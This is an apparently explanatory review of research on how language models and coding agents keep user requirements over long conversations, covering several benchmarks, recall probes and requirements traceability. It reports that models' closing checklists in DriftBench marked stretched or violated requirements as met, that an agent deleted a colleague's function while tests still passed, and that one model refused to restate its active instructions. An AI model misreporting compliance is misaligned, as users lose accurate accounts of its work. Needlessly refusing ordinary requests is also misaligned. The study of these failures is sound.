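The wording of a prohibition can also contribute to its failure. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined cases where a model used a word the prompt had told it to avoid. In just over a quarter of them, naming the word had made the model more likely to produce it. In another 40%, the instruction had made the word clearly less likely, but not enough to prevent it. The paper suggests naming a category instead, such as "Do not mention any cities" rather than "Do not say Paris".

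These experiments test rules about wording and layout, so applying the results to technical requirements takes some guesswork. In the logging service, the model might follow the ban on outside libraries as easily as a ban on "however" if the standard library covers everything the developer needs. If the usual solution is a popular package, the ban rules out what the model would normally write, and the model may break it as easily as the rule on bullet points.

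### Why one study finds a steep decline and another a flat line

Xu and colleagues found no decline between four and ten turns, and models met requirements from the opening message as often as requirements from the last message. Average scores on another benchmark, StateTrack-Bench, also stay nearly flat from turn to turn. The steep falls in *SEQUOR* do not contradict these results, because the tests differ in several ways that affect how scores change over a conversation.

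Length is the most obvious difference, although turns measure it only roughly because messages vary in length. Gamage ran a second version of the experiment with descriptions of twenty extra tools, which raised the average input at turn 5 from about 2,600 tokens to 12,600. The share of runs in which reports avoided bullet points fell from 73% to 50% for Mistral and from 60% to 10% for Qwen. Across all the models, the number of tokens predicted failures, but the number of turns did not.

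The content of the extra text matters too. In tests of two other models, Gamage replaced the tool descriptions with neutral ones of at least the same length. The neutral descriptions accounted for 38% of the added failures in Gemini 2.5 Flash and none in Llama 3.3 70B. Skill at reading long documents may not help much. Across five models, Jia and colleagues found only a weak correlation of 0.35 between scores on EvolIF and on a test of long-document understanding. DeepSeek-V3.2 came second on long documents and last on EvolIF. With so few models, this is only tentative evidence.

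The all-met score tends to fall as a conversation gains requirements, even if the model forgets nothing. In the format tests by Xu and colleagues, models met each requirement between 33% and 40% of the time whether a task had one, two or three, but they passed far fewer of the tasks with three. The added requirements account for some of the drop on the gradual schedule in *SEQUOR*, but not for the 26 points lost with a single requirement.

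How far scores can fall during a conversation also depends on the kind of requirement. Models often fail the strict format requirements used by Xu and colleagues even right after the user states them, so their scores have little room to fall. The filters in *SEQUOR* favour requirements that models can satisfy on most tasks, so success rates start high and can drop further.

Who wrote the earlier replies may matter just as much. Xu and colleagues gave every model a history written by strong models, whereas in *SEQUOR* each model continues from its own replies, so a reply that breaks a requirement stays in the transcript as a bad example. No experiment has run the same conversations both ways over fifty turns, so the size of this effect is unknown.

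Finally, stronger models and models that reason before answering fail less often. Xu and colleagues reported that turning on reasoning raised Qwen3.5 27B's pass rate on format tasks from 22.3% to 37.6%, about twice the gain from using the 27-billion-parameter version instead of the 4-billion one. Reasoning also increased the average reply from about 700 tokens to more than 5,000. On the Scale Labs leaderboard, GPT-5.1 scored 63.4% with reasoning and 51.2% without. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception, scoring 37.2% at its maximum reasoning setting and 56.0% with reasoning off.

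Most of the models in *SEQUOR* were small or mid-sized, and the best performer, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, was a budget model. It scored 60.6% on the Scale Labs leaderboard, about 11 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro. A top model would probably have lost less than Flash Lite over fifty turns, particularly with one requirement in force. Its performance is harder to predict when three requirements arrive one by one, since even Flash Lite lost 40 points in that setting.

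## How well coding agents keep requirements that arrive in stages

A chat model has to meet a standing requirement again in every reply, but a coding agent's work stays in the files. Once the logging service uses only the standard library, it will keep doing so until somebody edits the imports, even if the agent has lost track of the rule. Outdated decisions also persist. When the developer replaces CSV with JSON at turn 23, the code that writes the logs, its tests and perhaps a second program that reads the logs may all assume CSV. The agent has to find and change each of them without breaking the other requirements.

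Testing only the latest request would miss such breakage. *Cumulative testing* reruns the checks for the whole active set after every stage. At turn 23, it would cover the JSON output and R1, R2 and R3. When the user changes a requirement, the tester also has to replace the old check. Otherwise, the old check would fail a correct program because it no longer produces CSV.

### Single steps and whole projects

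Shen and colleagues built EvoCode-Bench to test coding agents cumulatively, so the tests after each round also cover features from earlier rounds. Its 26 tasks have 5 to 15 rounds each, 227 in total, and the agent keeps the same files and conversation throughout a task. In one 15-round task, the agent builds a program that processes data tables. Round 5 changes how the program computes checksums, the short codes that reveal whether a file has changed. Round 10 renames the field that stores them, and round 15 changes the codes used for saved snapshots. The tests run the program and check its output, not how the code is organised, so different designs can pass.

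The researchers gave 13 agents two scores. For the single-round score, they started the agent from a correct solution to all the earlier rounds and gave it one attempt at the next. For the multi-round score, the agent had to build on its own work, and a run ended at the first failed round, with no credit for the rounds after it. Each agent made four multi-round runs per task and got credit for a round if any run passed it.

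| Agent | Single-round score | Multi-round score | Tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.7 | 54.0 | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.4 | 52.4 | 38.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9 | 44.0 | 34.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 63.9 | 36.2 | 15.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 46.7 | 13.7 | 11.5% |

Twelve of the 13 agents scored 22 to 40 points higher on single-round tasks than on multi-round ones. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best single-round score but ranked third on multi-round tasks.

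Shen and colleagues conclude that much of the gap comes from the state of the agent's own earlier code. The scoring rule could produce a gap like this by itself, though. Suppose an agent has a 77% chance of passing any round, however good or bad its earlier code, and the task has nine rounds, which is about average. Because a run ends at the first failure, a single run would earn on average

(0.77 + 0.77² + … + 0.77⁹) / 9 ≈ 0.34, or about 34%.

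Taking the best of four runs would raise this figure to about 70% if the runs failed independently, and to less than that if they tended to fail at the same round. Opus 4.7's 54% lies between this figure and 70%. The gap therefore shows how much harder it is to finish a project than to complete one step, which is what a user cares about, but it doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from untidy or mistaken earlier work.

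The same caution applies to the decline over rounds. The average multi-round pass rate fell from 46.7% in round 1 to 21.3% in round 5 and 7.7% in round 10. The single-round rate stayed between 52% and 57% from round 3 to round 8, so the later instructions were evidently not much harder in themselves. But the round 10 multi-round figure counts every run that ended earlier as a failure, and only the longer tasks have a tenth round.

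Changes to earlier requirements made a round harder. In the early rounds, agents passed 43.2% of rounds that added something, 31.9% of rounds that corrected earlier behaviour and 25.0% of rounds that overturned a basic assumption. Agents also failed in different ways depending on how far they got. Weak agents mostly failed near the start, before any requirement had changed. Agents in the middle group lasted longer, and many of their failures involved old behaviour they should have removed. The strongest agents more often broke something that had worked.

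In four of the tasks, the standing requirements were in a project document, and the user might say only that the document had changed. Agents averaged 50.1 on these tasks, compared with about 21 on the other 22. Four tasks are too few to show that people should put their requirements in a file. Nobody ran the same task with and without the document, so these four may have been easier for other reasons. They were also about one round shorter on average, which helps because a run ends at the first failure.

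### Everything upfront or one stage at a time

EvoCode-Bench has no version in which the user states every requirement at the start, so it cannot show whether working in stages helps or hurts. Feng and colleagues made that comparison with FeatureLoop, a set of 61 tasks in 34 existing software projects. They tested 12 models, all with Claude Code as the harness. Each task had the same final requirements and the same final tests in three versions:

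- the user states everything upfront, and the agent delivers the result in one session;
- the user starts with one request and adds the others in stages, without reporting faults;
- the user adds requirements in stages and also reports faults, with up to two corrections per stage.

The table gives the share of tasks in which the final program met every requirement and still did everything it had done before the work began.

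| Model | Upfront | In stages | In stages with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0% | 68.9% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.5% | 62.3% | 70.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 39.3% | 54.1% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 37.7% | 57.4% | 70.5% |
| GLM 5.3 | 44.3% | 50.8% | 65.6% |
| Grok 4.6 | 27.9% | 37.7% | 63.9% |
| Hy3 | 21.3% | 32.8% | 36.1% |
| Average of all 12 | 40.3% | 51.6% | 64.1% |

All 12 models did better when requirements arrived in stages than when they were all given upfront, and better still when the user could also correct their work. This is strong evidence that giving requirements in stages does not have to hurt performance. The reason for the improvement is less certain. An agent working in stages can concentrate on one group of requirements at a time, but it also gets more turns to work. When corrections were allowed, the user sent an average of 2.3 further requests and 2.4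 corrections per task after the opening request. No version gave the agent the full list and then several more turns to review its work, so some of the 11-point gain from stages could come from the extra turns.

Users in FeatureLoop only add requirements and never replace or withdraw one, so the tasks also leave out the hardest kind of change. *SpecPath* studies these reversals, and EvoCode-Bench suggests that they would have lowered the staged scores.

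Corrections helped less than the final scores suggest. When a stage failed its tests and the user reported the fault, the agent got everything working within two attempts only 15.4% of the time. This is compatible with a 12.5-point rise in final success because an unrepaired fault makes every later stage fail, so one fault can count as several failed stages. Allowing corrections also increased the average number of tokens per run by 47%.

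Agents usually handled the newest request. When it contained information they could not have had earlier, they implemented it at the first attempt in 77.3% of cases. They had more trouble keeping the other requirements met. Of successful repairs, 20.9% left some other stated requirement unmet, and 11.4% of working requirements later broke. Models can reach the same final score with different weaknesses. DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4.1 Flash both completed 70.5% of tasks, but V4 repaired about twice as large a share of its failed stages, while V4.1 broke less of what already worked.

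Many agents stopped too early because they had tested the wrong thing. In 75.3% of the unsuccessful runs, the agent either skipped a relevant check of what the user would do or tested a stand-in, such as an internal function. In one example, a new routine for merging data passed the agent's own test, but the live service kept using the old routine. For the logging service, the equivalent mistake would be to time only the function that formats a log record and conclude that the whole service answers within 200 milliseconds.

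### The 39% drop from splitting a request

An older and better-known result seems to suggest the opposite. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, found that models scored 39% lower on average when a user revealed a request piece by piece. The paper first came out in 2025 and tested models that are now old, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The researchers took complete requests from existing tests and cut them into fragments, which they call shards. One request asked for a function that detects whether a bank balance ever falls below zero. In the split version, the user first asked for the function and only later mentioned that the input was a list of whole numbers and the balance started at zero. A language model played the user and revealed at most one fragment per turn. Nobody told the assistant that more information was coming.

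The six kinds of task were Python functions, database queries, calls to other software, arithmetic problems, table captions and summaries. Fifteen models attempted each request ten times in each of three forms: the original, the fragments spread over a conversation, and the fragments as a list in one message. The list controlled for the rewording. Models kept 95% of their original performance with it, so the loss in the conversations came from spreading the information over turns. GPT-4.1, for example, scored 96.6 on the original Python requests, 88.7 on the lists and 72.6 on the conversations.

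Most of the loss was in consistency. Laban and colleagues compared each model's better and worse attempts at the same request and found that scores near the top of the range fell by about 16%, while the gap between good and bad attempts more than doubled. The models tended to give a complete answer before they had enough information, guess at what was missing, and then build on that answer when the missing facts arrived. Repeating all the earlier fragments in each new message improved results, but not to the level of a single complete request. The researchers recommend gathering the requirements into one message and starting a new conversation when an old one has gone wrong.

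Later tests have found smaller losses, though not for every model or task. In February 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported that when Laban's team reran the test, the average drop was 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on the Python tasks. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-v3.2-Thinking, a reasoning model, still did badly. Training may remove much of the problem. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), researchers trained five models to hold back during the early turns and to answer at the end as they would a complete request, and concluded that this kind of loss is largely avoidable.

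*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) is the most useful follow-up for coding agents. Its simulated user reveals details, changes some of them and switches from one task to a related one, doing each twice over seven turns. The user always ends up at the original request, so the original tests still apply. On arithmetic problems, GPT 5.5's score fell from 99.0% to 80.5%. On 50 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, where an agent repairs faults in real software, its score fell only from 86% to 80%, a difference of three tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost one task and DeepSeek V3.2 lost none.

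Three other models dropped to zero on the same software tasks, including GPT 5.1, which had solved 72% of them as single requests. These zeros are probably weak evidence about how well the models keep requirements, because Tack and colleagues allowed most models 100 tool calls per turn and several agents used them all, mostly on searching through files. DeepSeek V3.2, whose score did not drop, was one of two models allowed 200 calls because it reached the lower limit too easily. A user who sees an agent run out of tool calls might do better to allow it more than to restate the requirements.

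### Why the two results can both be right

Each of Laban's fragments is part of a description, and the model cannot write the right function until it has the other parts. Each FeatureLoop stage, by contrast, is a piece of work that makes sense by itself, such as adding a menu command that creates connected shapes in a drawing program. The agent can finish, run and fix that work before the next request arrives. It can also consult the existing project, whereas Laban's models had only the conversation and could not run their code.

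The baselines also differed. GPT-4.1 solved nearly all the Python requests when it received them whole, so splitting them could lower its score but hardly raise it. In FeatureLoop, agents failed 60% of tasks when they got all the requirements upfront, which left room for another way of working to help.

One possible reason for that low upfront score is the number of requirements an agent has to satisfy together. Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) studied this without any conversation in *Constraint decay*. They asked agents to build the same web service many times, with the same 19 operations and the same tests of its behaviour. Every prompt named a web framework and added up to three requirements about the code's structure: a layered architecture, a particular database, and a particular library for accessing it.

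Among agents that could do the basic task, the share of behaviour checks passed fell by an average of 30 points from the simplest prompts to the fullest. With a minimal harness, Qwen3-Coder-Next fell from 86.4% to 46.1%. The drop also depended on the harness. GPT-5-mini lost 28 points with the minimal one but under 14 with OpenHands, which has dedicated tools for editing, searching and tracking tasks.

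The agents received all the requirements in the first message, so what Dente and colleagues call "constraint decay" is not a decline over time. The fall could also have happened without the agents overlooking any requirements, because a service with a database and an extra library has more parts that can fail, and faulty database code was the leading cause of the errors. Similarly, an agent in a staged test may do worse after its fourth requirement than after its first only because the program is harder to write, which is another reason to run a single-turn baseline.

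These results suggest that developers should tell the agent at the start about any requirement that would be hard to add later, such as the ban on outside libraries, and give it every detail of a feature before it begins that feature. The agent can then work in pieces small enough to test. Neither FeatureLoop nor Laban's experiment tested this combination, so it is only a reasonable inference. It also assumes that the developer knows the requirements in advance. In FeatureLoop, 85 of the 147 later groups of requirements depended on something the agent could not have learned earlier, and in real projects the developer often doesn't know it yet either.

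### Requirements that arrive while the agent is working

In the tests so far, the user waits for the agent to finish before asking for something else, but real users also interrupt. In *SWE-Shift*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) saved an agent's work partway through a task and had the agent continue from that point twice, once undisturbed and once after a change that affected the task. The changes included edits by a colleague, expired evidence and new requirements. All 17 systems did worse after a change. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 67.35% of the undisturbed continuations and 24.79% of the changed ones.

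Only some of these changes concern what the user wants. When the change was a newly disclosed fact or constraint, 13 of the 17 systems never succeeded in both continuations. Claude Fable 5.1 did so in 16.2% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 14.9%. Part of the loss comes from extra work, because the changed task has to pass checks that the original did not. The experiment has no version in which the agent receives the same information between stages, so it can't show how much the interruption itself hurts performance. Across all kinds of change, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in both continuations about 20 percentage points less often when the change came late than when it came early, though a few other models did slightly better with late changes.

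One of the failed runs shows why cumulative tests need to cover more than the original task. While GPT-5.6 Sol was fixing a bug in Django, a Python web framework, a colleague added a function to the code. The agent used the new function at first, then deleted it. All 39 original tests passed, and only a separate check for the colleague's work detected the deletion.

Some requirements concern how the agent works and what it hands over, so testing the program cannot reveal whether they were met. In Wang, Hou and colleagues' *PersonaCodeBench* (2026), a simulated user gradually discloses requirements of this kind, such as a plain explanation of the repair, or a solution that works for somebody who cannot install software. An agent succeeds at a task only if its code is correct and it meets the user's added requirements. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting, succeeded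 in 48 of 100 tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 in 40. These rates are probably lower than in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the tasks partly by looking for ones that a smaller model, GPT-6 Luna, could solve alone but failed once the user's requirements were added.

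## Telling a forgotten requirement from one that is remembered and broken

If a user bans outside libraries and the model later imports one in a logging service, the import alone does not show whether the ban was no longer in the model's input or the model ignored it. Adding the ban back may fix the first problem, but in the second the ban was already in the input.

### Asking one copy and testing another

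A user can tell the two cases apart by making two copies of the conversation, each ending just before the faulty reply. In one copy, the user sends a *recall probe*, such as "List every requirement that currently applies to this work, and do nothing else." In the other, the user gives the original task again without a reminder. The probe and the task need separate copies because the answer to the probe would restate the requirements just before the task.

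| Copy asked to restate | Copy given the task | Likely explanation | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the requirement | Meets it | The first failure was a chance lapse | Repeat the task several times, and check every output |
| States the requirement | Breaks it | The requirement is available, but the model isn't applying it | Restate it beside the task, check the result and ask for a correction |
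| Omits the requirement | Meets it | The model complies by habit or copies its earlier work, or the probe failed | Reword the probe, and restate the requirement before the work changes |
| Omits the requirement | Breaks it | The requirement is missing from the input, or the model never registered it | Search the input for it, then state it again as a standing rule |

In the last case, if the search doesn't find the text, the harness probably removed it, for example through compaction. If the text is still there, the model probably never treated it as a standing requirement.

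Each copy of the conversation must contain what the model received, including any summary that replaced older messages, and a coding agent's files must be restored to their earlier state. The same input can produce different outputs, so running each copy once gives weak evidence.

Two more copies can narrow down the cause. One is the single-turn baseline, which shows whether the model can meet the requirements at all. The other replaces one earlier reply with "Acknowledged", as in the replays by Li and colleagues. Most of their single replacements changed nothing, so finding the reply that caused the trouble can take many attempts.

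### Research proposals that depart from the brief

DriftBench uses the recall probe in research planning, where no test suite will reveal a broken requirement. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026), models write study proposals from 38 research briefs. Each brief has an objective, five to eight hard requirements and a few "banned moves". A brief on measles, for example, excludes counties with fewer than 10,000 residents and forbids using social media to estimate vaccine hesitancy.

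Seven models from five companies worked on every brief under four conditions, twice each:

- a single message asking for a final proposal;
- six turns, with the user saying only "Continue." between the first proposal and the last;
- six turns of pressure, with requests such as "Make it more novel and more publishable, but keep it feasible";
- the same six turns plus two checkpoints, where the model had to go back over the brief.

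This produced 2,116 scored runs. The system prompt told the models to refuse any refinement that would violate a hard requirement. After each of the first five turns, a prompt in a separate copy of the conversation asked the model to reproduce the brief's objective, requirements and banned moves word for word.

The models recalled the items almost perfectly, and every final probe answer that fitted within the length limit passed the test of reproducing at least 80% of them. Many of the proposals still departed from the brief. Two model judges scored how well each proposal kept the hard requirements, from 0 to 4, and anything below 4 counted as imperfect. Kruthof calls the share of pressure runs with a passed probe but an imperfect proposal the "knows-but-violates" rate.

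| Model | Rate with Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | Rate with GPT-5.4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.8% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 95.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.4% | 96.1% |

GPT-5.4 did best under both judges, including the one that was not scoring its own output. Which model did worst depends on the judge, and Kruthof has withdrawn an earlier claim that it was Sonnet. Most proposals scored 3 or 4, so a judge that is half a point stricter moves many of them below full marks. The effect of pressure varies less between judges, lowering the average score by about a third of a point under either one.

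These rates also include failures that the conversation did not cause. In the original scoring, where GPT-5.4 judged Sonnet and Opus judged the other models, 33.2% of single-message proposals fell short of full marks. The share was 31.3% when the extra turns said only "Continue." and 53.2% under pressure, when they repeatedly asked for improvements to the proposal. Extra turns alone therefore did not visibly increase the share, while pressure added about 20 percentage points. With GPT-5.4 as judge, GPT-5.4's own average was 3.58 in both the single-message and pressure conditions, so pressure probably did not cause its 42.1% rate.

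"Violates" is a strong word for most of these cases, because the Opus judge gave 91.1% of them a score of 3, which means that the proposal broke no requirement outright but stretched one or handled it ambiguously. Human raters were harsher. Four people, including Kruthof, rated 109 proposals, and each proposal received three ratings. They found an outright violation in 2 of 26 single-message proposals and 15 of 41 written under pressure. When people and a model judge both checked the same 486 requirements one by one, people marked 27 as violated and the judge marked none.

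The human raters also disagreed with each other at times. Their counts ranged from one rater's 15 violations in a set of 55 proposals to another rater's 86 in a different set. The judge also saw each model's closing checklist, which Kruthof hid from the raters, and may have relied on the model's claims. Together, these results suggest that clear violations under pressure were common, but that their rate was well below the highest rates in the table.

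In five of the models, the closing checklists flagged none of the 282 cases of a stretched or violated requirement that a judge found in runs with pressure or checkpoints. The model listed the requirement in its checklist in 229 of these cases, marking it as met in 223 and giving no verdict in the other six.

If the models had forgotten the brief, the checkpoints should have solved the problem, but they helped only some models. Qwen's rate fell from 55.4% to 36.0%, and Sonnet's fell from 98.7% to 86.8% with GPT-5.4 as the judge. In the few dozen runs where the length limit did not cut off Sonnet's final proposal, its rate fell further, from 100% to 55%. Llama and Flash-Lite improved by only a few points, and Gemini Pro did not improve.

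Kruthof also ran a pilot with ten software briefs, but the result was less clear. Flash-Lite fell short of full marks in 16 of 20 runs under pressure, much as it had with research briefs, but it also did so in 19 of 20 single-message runs, so the pressure result isn't good evidence of drift. The judge found no outright violations in any of the pilot's runs.

### One requirement and up to twelve turns

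StateTrack-Bench, by Zhu and Yuan, uses shorter requirements and doesn't push the model to change its work. The user states one standing requirement, asks related questions that never repeat it, and then makes a request that tests it. The five types of requirement are numerical limits, formats, personas, facts to remember and conditional rules. In one conversation, the user told GPT-5.4 never to recommend a product above $50, and eight turns later it recommended $349 headphones.

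Seven models each produced 125 scored replies, after 3, 5, 7, 10 or 12 turns. They succeeded 91% of the time overall, with almost no change from turn 3 (90.9%) to turn 12 (90.0%). Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 47 of the 79 failures, and DeepSeek V4 Flash had none. Zhu and Yuan then tested recall in a copy of each failed conversation. The model could still restate the requirement in 70 of the 79 cases (88.6%). Without Gemini, the figure was 27 of 32 (84.4%).

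A smaller audit by the same researchers casts doubt on this percentage, which seems to strongly support the idea that models remember requirements and break them anyway. In the main test, a reply could fail either by breaking the requirement or by answering the immediate request badly. The audit scored these separately for 70 replies. Thirty failed overall, but only 13 of them broke the requirement, and the model could restate it in three of those 13.

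The other ten came from Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which together passed only one of 20 recall probes. Yet they kept the requirement in nine of their 20 replies, so failing the probe did not mean that they had lost it. In one case, Sonnet followed the rule and then refused to state it. The probe was worded as a request for "all active instructions or constraints", which a model may treat as an attempt to extract confidential instructions. A user who gets a refusal can ask about the work instead, for example "What must this service satisfy?"

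Zhu and Yuan's third test is more convincing because programs did the checking. It left out Gemini and ran 72 conversations at each of three lengths, up to 50 turns. At turn 50, models kept the requirement in 65 of the 72 conversations. In the other seven they broke it but could still restate it. Five of those seven failures involved counting something in the reply. The test covered only numerical limits, formats and conditional rules.

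The flat average also applies only to the first twelve turns. In a pilot with 40 longer conversations per model, GPT-5.4's success rate was 82.5% at turn 50, compared with 96% at turn 12 in the main test.

Zhu and Yuan tried *structured state anchoring* to help models apply the requirements they can restate. At each turn, the harness precedes the request with a labelled list of active requirements, worded as conditions it can check. It then checks the reply and allows up to two retries. The table compares this with a plain reminder at turn 12.

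| Model | No help | Plain reminder | Structured list with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.0% | 97.6% | 99.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.0% | 92.0% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0% | 65.6% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 96.0% | 97.6% | 98.4% |

With 25 conversations per model at this length, each one would be worth four percentage points, so the gains for GPT-5.4 and Qwen amount to less than one conversation. Only Gemini's gain is large enough to take seriously. Several of the percentages can't come from 25 conversations, and the paper gives two conflicting sets of averages for the five requirement types.

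Zhu and Yuan attribute 62% of the improvement to the list, 14% to the checkable wording and 24% to the checks and retries. The list alone used about 13% more tokens, and the full method used 18% to 47% more. The list also has to be up to date. After a user had changed or withdrawn a requirement, models given an outdated list followed the old version in 26 of 35 cases, compared with once when they had no list and never when they had a corrected one.

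### What a correct restatement proves

In DriftBench, the brief was in the model's input every time it answered the probe, so the probe does not test memory, as Kruthof points out. It shows that the model can find and reproduce the text when asked, but not that the model had the requirement in mind while writing.

In the measles brief, whether Flash-Lite appeared to remember the population limit depended on when it was asked. Its first proposal excluded counties with fewer than 1,000 residents instead of 10,000, and every later proposal repeated the mistake. When asked to restate the brief, the model correctly gave 10,000 after turns 1, 3 and 5, but 1,000 after turns 2 and 4. Both figures were in the transcript, 10,000 from the user and 1,000 from the model's own work. A user who asked only after turn 4 would have concluded that the model had forgotten the limit, even though it gave the correct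 figure after turn 5.

Asking may also help the model retrieve something it would not have used unprompted. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two versions of the same conversations. In one, a user mentions putting a cello in a taxi's boot and, many messages later, says they have arrived. The assistant should remind them about the cello. In the other, the user asks where the cello is. GPT-4o answered at least 98% of such questions correctly in conversations of up to 100,000 tokens, but its rate of unprompted reminders fell from over 90% in the shortest conversations to under 40% in the longest.

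Most users in TriggerBench never ask for a reminder, so the model must also infer that they would want one. A stated requirement removes the need for this inference. When the user asked for a warning in advance, GPT-4.1's success on tasks like the cello one rose from 57.4% to 100% in short conversations and from 31.5% to 80.6% in conversations of 40,000 tokens. The drop from 100% to 80.6% suggests that longer conversations can also make a model less likely to follow explicit instructions.

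A correct answer to the probe rules out the explanation that the requirement has disappeared from the input, but it does not show that the model used the requirement when writing the faulty reply. "Available but not applied" therefore describes this result more accurately than "remembered but broken". A reminder can still help in this case because, like the probe, it directs the model to the requirement.

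### Why an available requirement goes unused

Remembering a requirement and following it appear to be separate abilities. Varshney and Yadav trained a small model to write out the current requirements before each reply. It got the list exactly right in 92% of turns on familiar kinds of requirement, yet it relapsed more than twice as often as before the training. Asking the untrained model to write such a list also reduced the share of active requirements it met, from 79% to 59%, because the list was almost always wrong.

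A model's internal activity can contain information that its answers don't reflect. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) describes a simple classifier trained on the internal activity of Qwen 2.5 7B as it read medical cases. The classifier separated dangerous from harmless cases almost perfectly, while the model's written answers identified only 45.1% of the dangerous ones. The classifier's success does not prove, however, that the model could have used the information.

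Several causes could produce this gap in a conversation, and more than one may operate at once. The most familiar is that an instruction influences the reply less as more text follows it. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) offers some support. Its experiments increased the weight a model's attention gives the instruction, and the model tended to follow it better. But a constant increase worked as well as one that grew with the length of the text, so the benefit may have little to do with distance. This explanation also fits DriftBench's results poorly. The benchmark's longest conversation filled only 6.3% of the context window, and most of Flash-Lite's decline came at turn 2, when the user first asked for something more novel.

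That timing suggests a conflict between the requirement and the latest message. A request for one more component may be hard to satisfy within a fixed budget, and the model may give priority to the newer request. The models were instructed to object, but they openly proposed relaxing the requirement in only two of the 282 cases. GPT-5.4 did well with the same requests, so the conflict does not make failure inevitable. A user can reduce the conflict by stating the priority in the request, for example, "Add a component only if the total stays under budget."

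A demanding task can also make a model less likely to follow a requirement, even when the two don't conflict. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) gave three models a writing task with a formatting rule, and they followed the rule 86% to 89% of the time. Adding five arithmetic problems to the same message reduced this to between 67% and 72%, even without a long conversation. Compliance fell most for rules about the end of the reply. A prompt that put the rule under its own heading and ended with a reminder raised the rate to at least 93%, but it also left out the original writing task, so the reminder explains only part of the increase.

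Some requirements are hard to carry out. Most of the turn-50 failures in StateTrack-Bench involved counting, and a better memory would not have helped. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) describes Claude Opus 4.7 trying to write sentence pairs with a mirrored structure. The model drafted, counted and revised, but was still off by one word in two of three pairs. For such requirements, a program should do the counting and return the result to the model.

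The model's earlier work may be the hardest influence to remove. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) attributes most failures in its multi-turn tests to the model continuing to follow its previous replies, whether or not they were sound. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), some failed conversations recovered when researchers removed the assistant's past replies. Flash-Lite's 1,000 residents look like an example of the same problem. If the user starts a new conversation, as Laban and colleagues recommend, it should include only the parts of the old work that the user has checked. A coding agent's files should also be clean, because the agent may copy a forbidden import from the code as easily as from the transcript.

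Before starting again, a user can tell the model exactly which requirement it broke. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) cites earlier research showing that models struggle to correct themselves without outside feedback but can often fix an error when given its location. In DriftBench, however, the benefit was less consistent. Kruthof used a second model to detect violations and list them in a warning before the next turn. Flash-Lite's knows-but-violates rate fell from 76.3% to 50.0%, but the warnings made no clear difference to Sonnet, Llama or Qwen.

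## What requirements traceability demands and which parts carry over

Somebody has to know the requirements to remind a model of one or point out which one it broke. Engineers on large projects have the same problem for years at a time, with many people changing the work, and they use requirements traceability to deal with it. *Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability* (Rempel, 2016) quotes Gotel and Finkelstein's 1994 definition of requirements traceability as the ability to "describe and follow the life of a requirement" forwards and backwards.

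Traceability means following a requirement backwards to the person, meeting or document it came from, and forwards to the design, code and tests that came out of it. Gotel and Finkelstein treated these as separate problems, divided by the moment when the requirement enters the official specification. The material from before that moment is mostly informal, such as interviews and meeting notes, and is easy to lose. According to Jarke (1998), it holds the reasons and the politics behind a requirement. Ruiz, Hu and Dalpiaz (2023), in *Why don't we trace?*, report that practitioners in Gotel and Finkelstein's study had trouble finding and reaching the sources of their requirements, especially when the work was split across several teams.

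### The parts of the practice

NASA's *Systems Engineering Handbook* describes how to trace requirements on projects where a mistake can destroy a spacecraft. Each requirement has an identifier, so people can still refer to it after its wording changes, and a link to its source, usually a higher-level requirement or a customer expectation. Engineers may also derive a requirement from a design decision if the level above agrees. If a requirement has neither a source nor this agreement, engineers are to assume that either the tracing went wrong or the requirement is "gold plating", an extra they should remove.

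Engineers usually also record the reason for each requirement, called its rationale, which helps whoever has to decide years later whether it still applies. The links run both ways, so a reader can trace a customer's need to the test for it, or a piece of code back to whoever wanted it.

After a formal review, the requirements become a *baseline*, an agreed version that everyone works from. Changing it requires a request, an assessment of the effects on cost, schedule and the other requirements, and approval from a Configuration Control Board. NASA wants the board to compare the effects of the change with the consequences of refusing it, and wants somebody to check that the affected documents get updated. SEBoK's *Requirements Management*, part of an online reference work for systems engineers, also ties managing requirements to baselines and change control. Rempel lists ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148,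 the international standard for requirements engineering, among the standards that call for traceability, citing the 2011 edition that preceded the 2018 revision.

Finally, engineers have to show that the product meets each requirement, usually by one of four methods. A *test* of the logging service would mean timing thousands of requests and comparing the result with the 200-millisecond limit. An *analysis* would mean calculating how the response time should grow if traffic increased tenfold. An *inspection* would mean reading the import statements to look for outside libraries, and a *demonstration* would mean running the service and watching it write a log in JSON.

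A *traceability matrix* puts all of this in a table. Three rows for the logging service might look like this, with invented reasons:

| ID | Requirement | Source | Rationale | Implemented in | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Standard library only | Turn 1 | The servers cannot download packages | Every module | Inspection of the imports |
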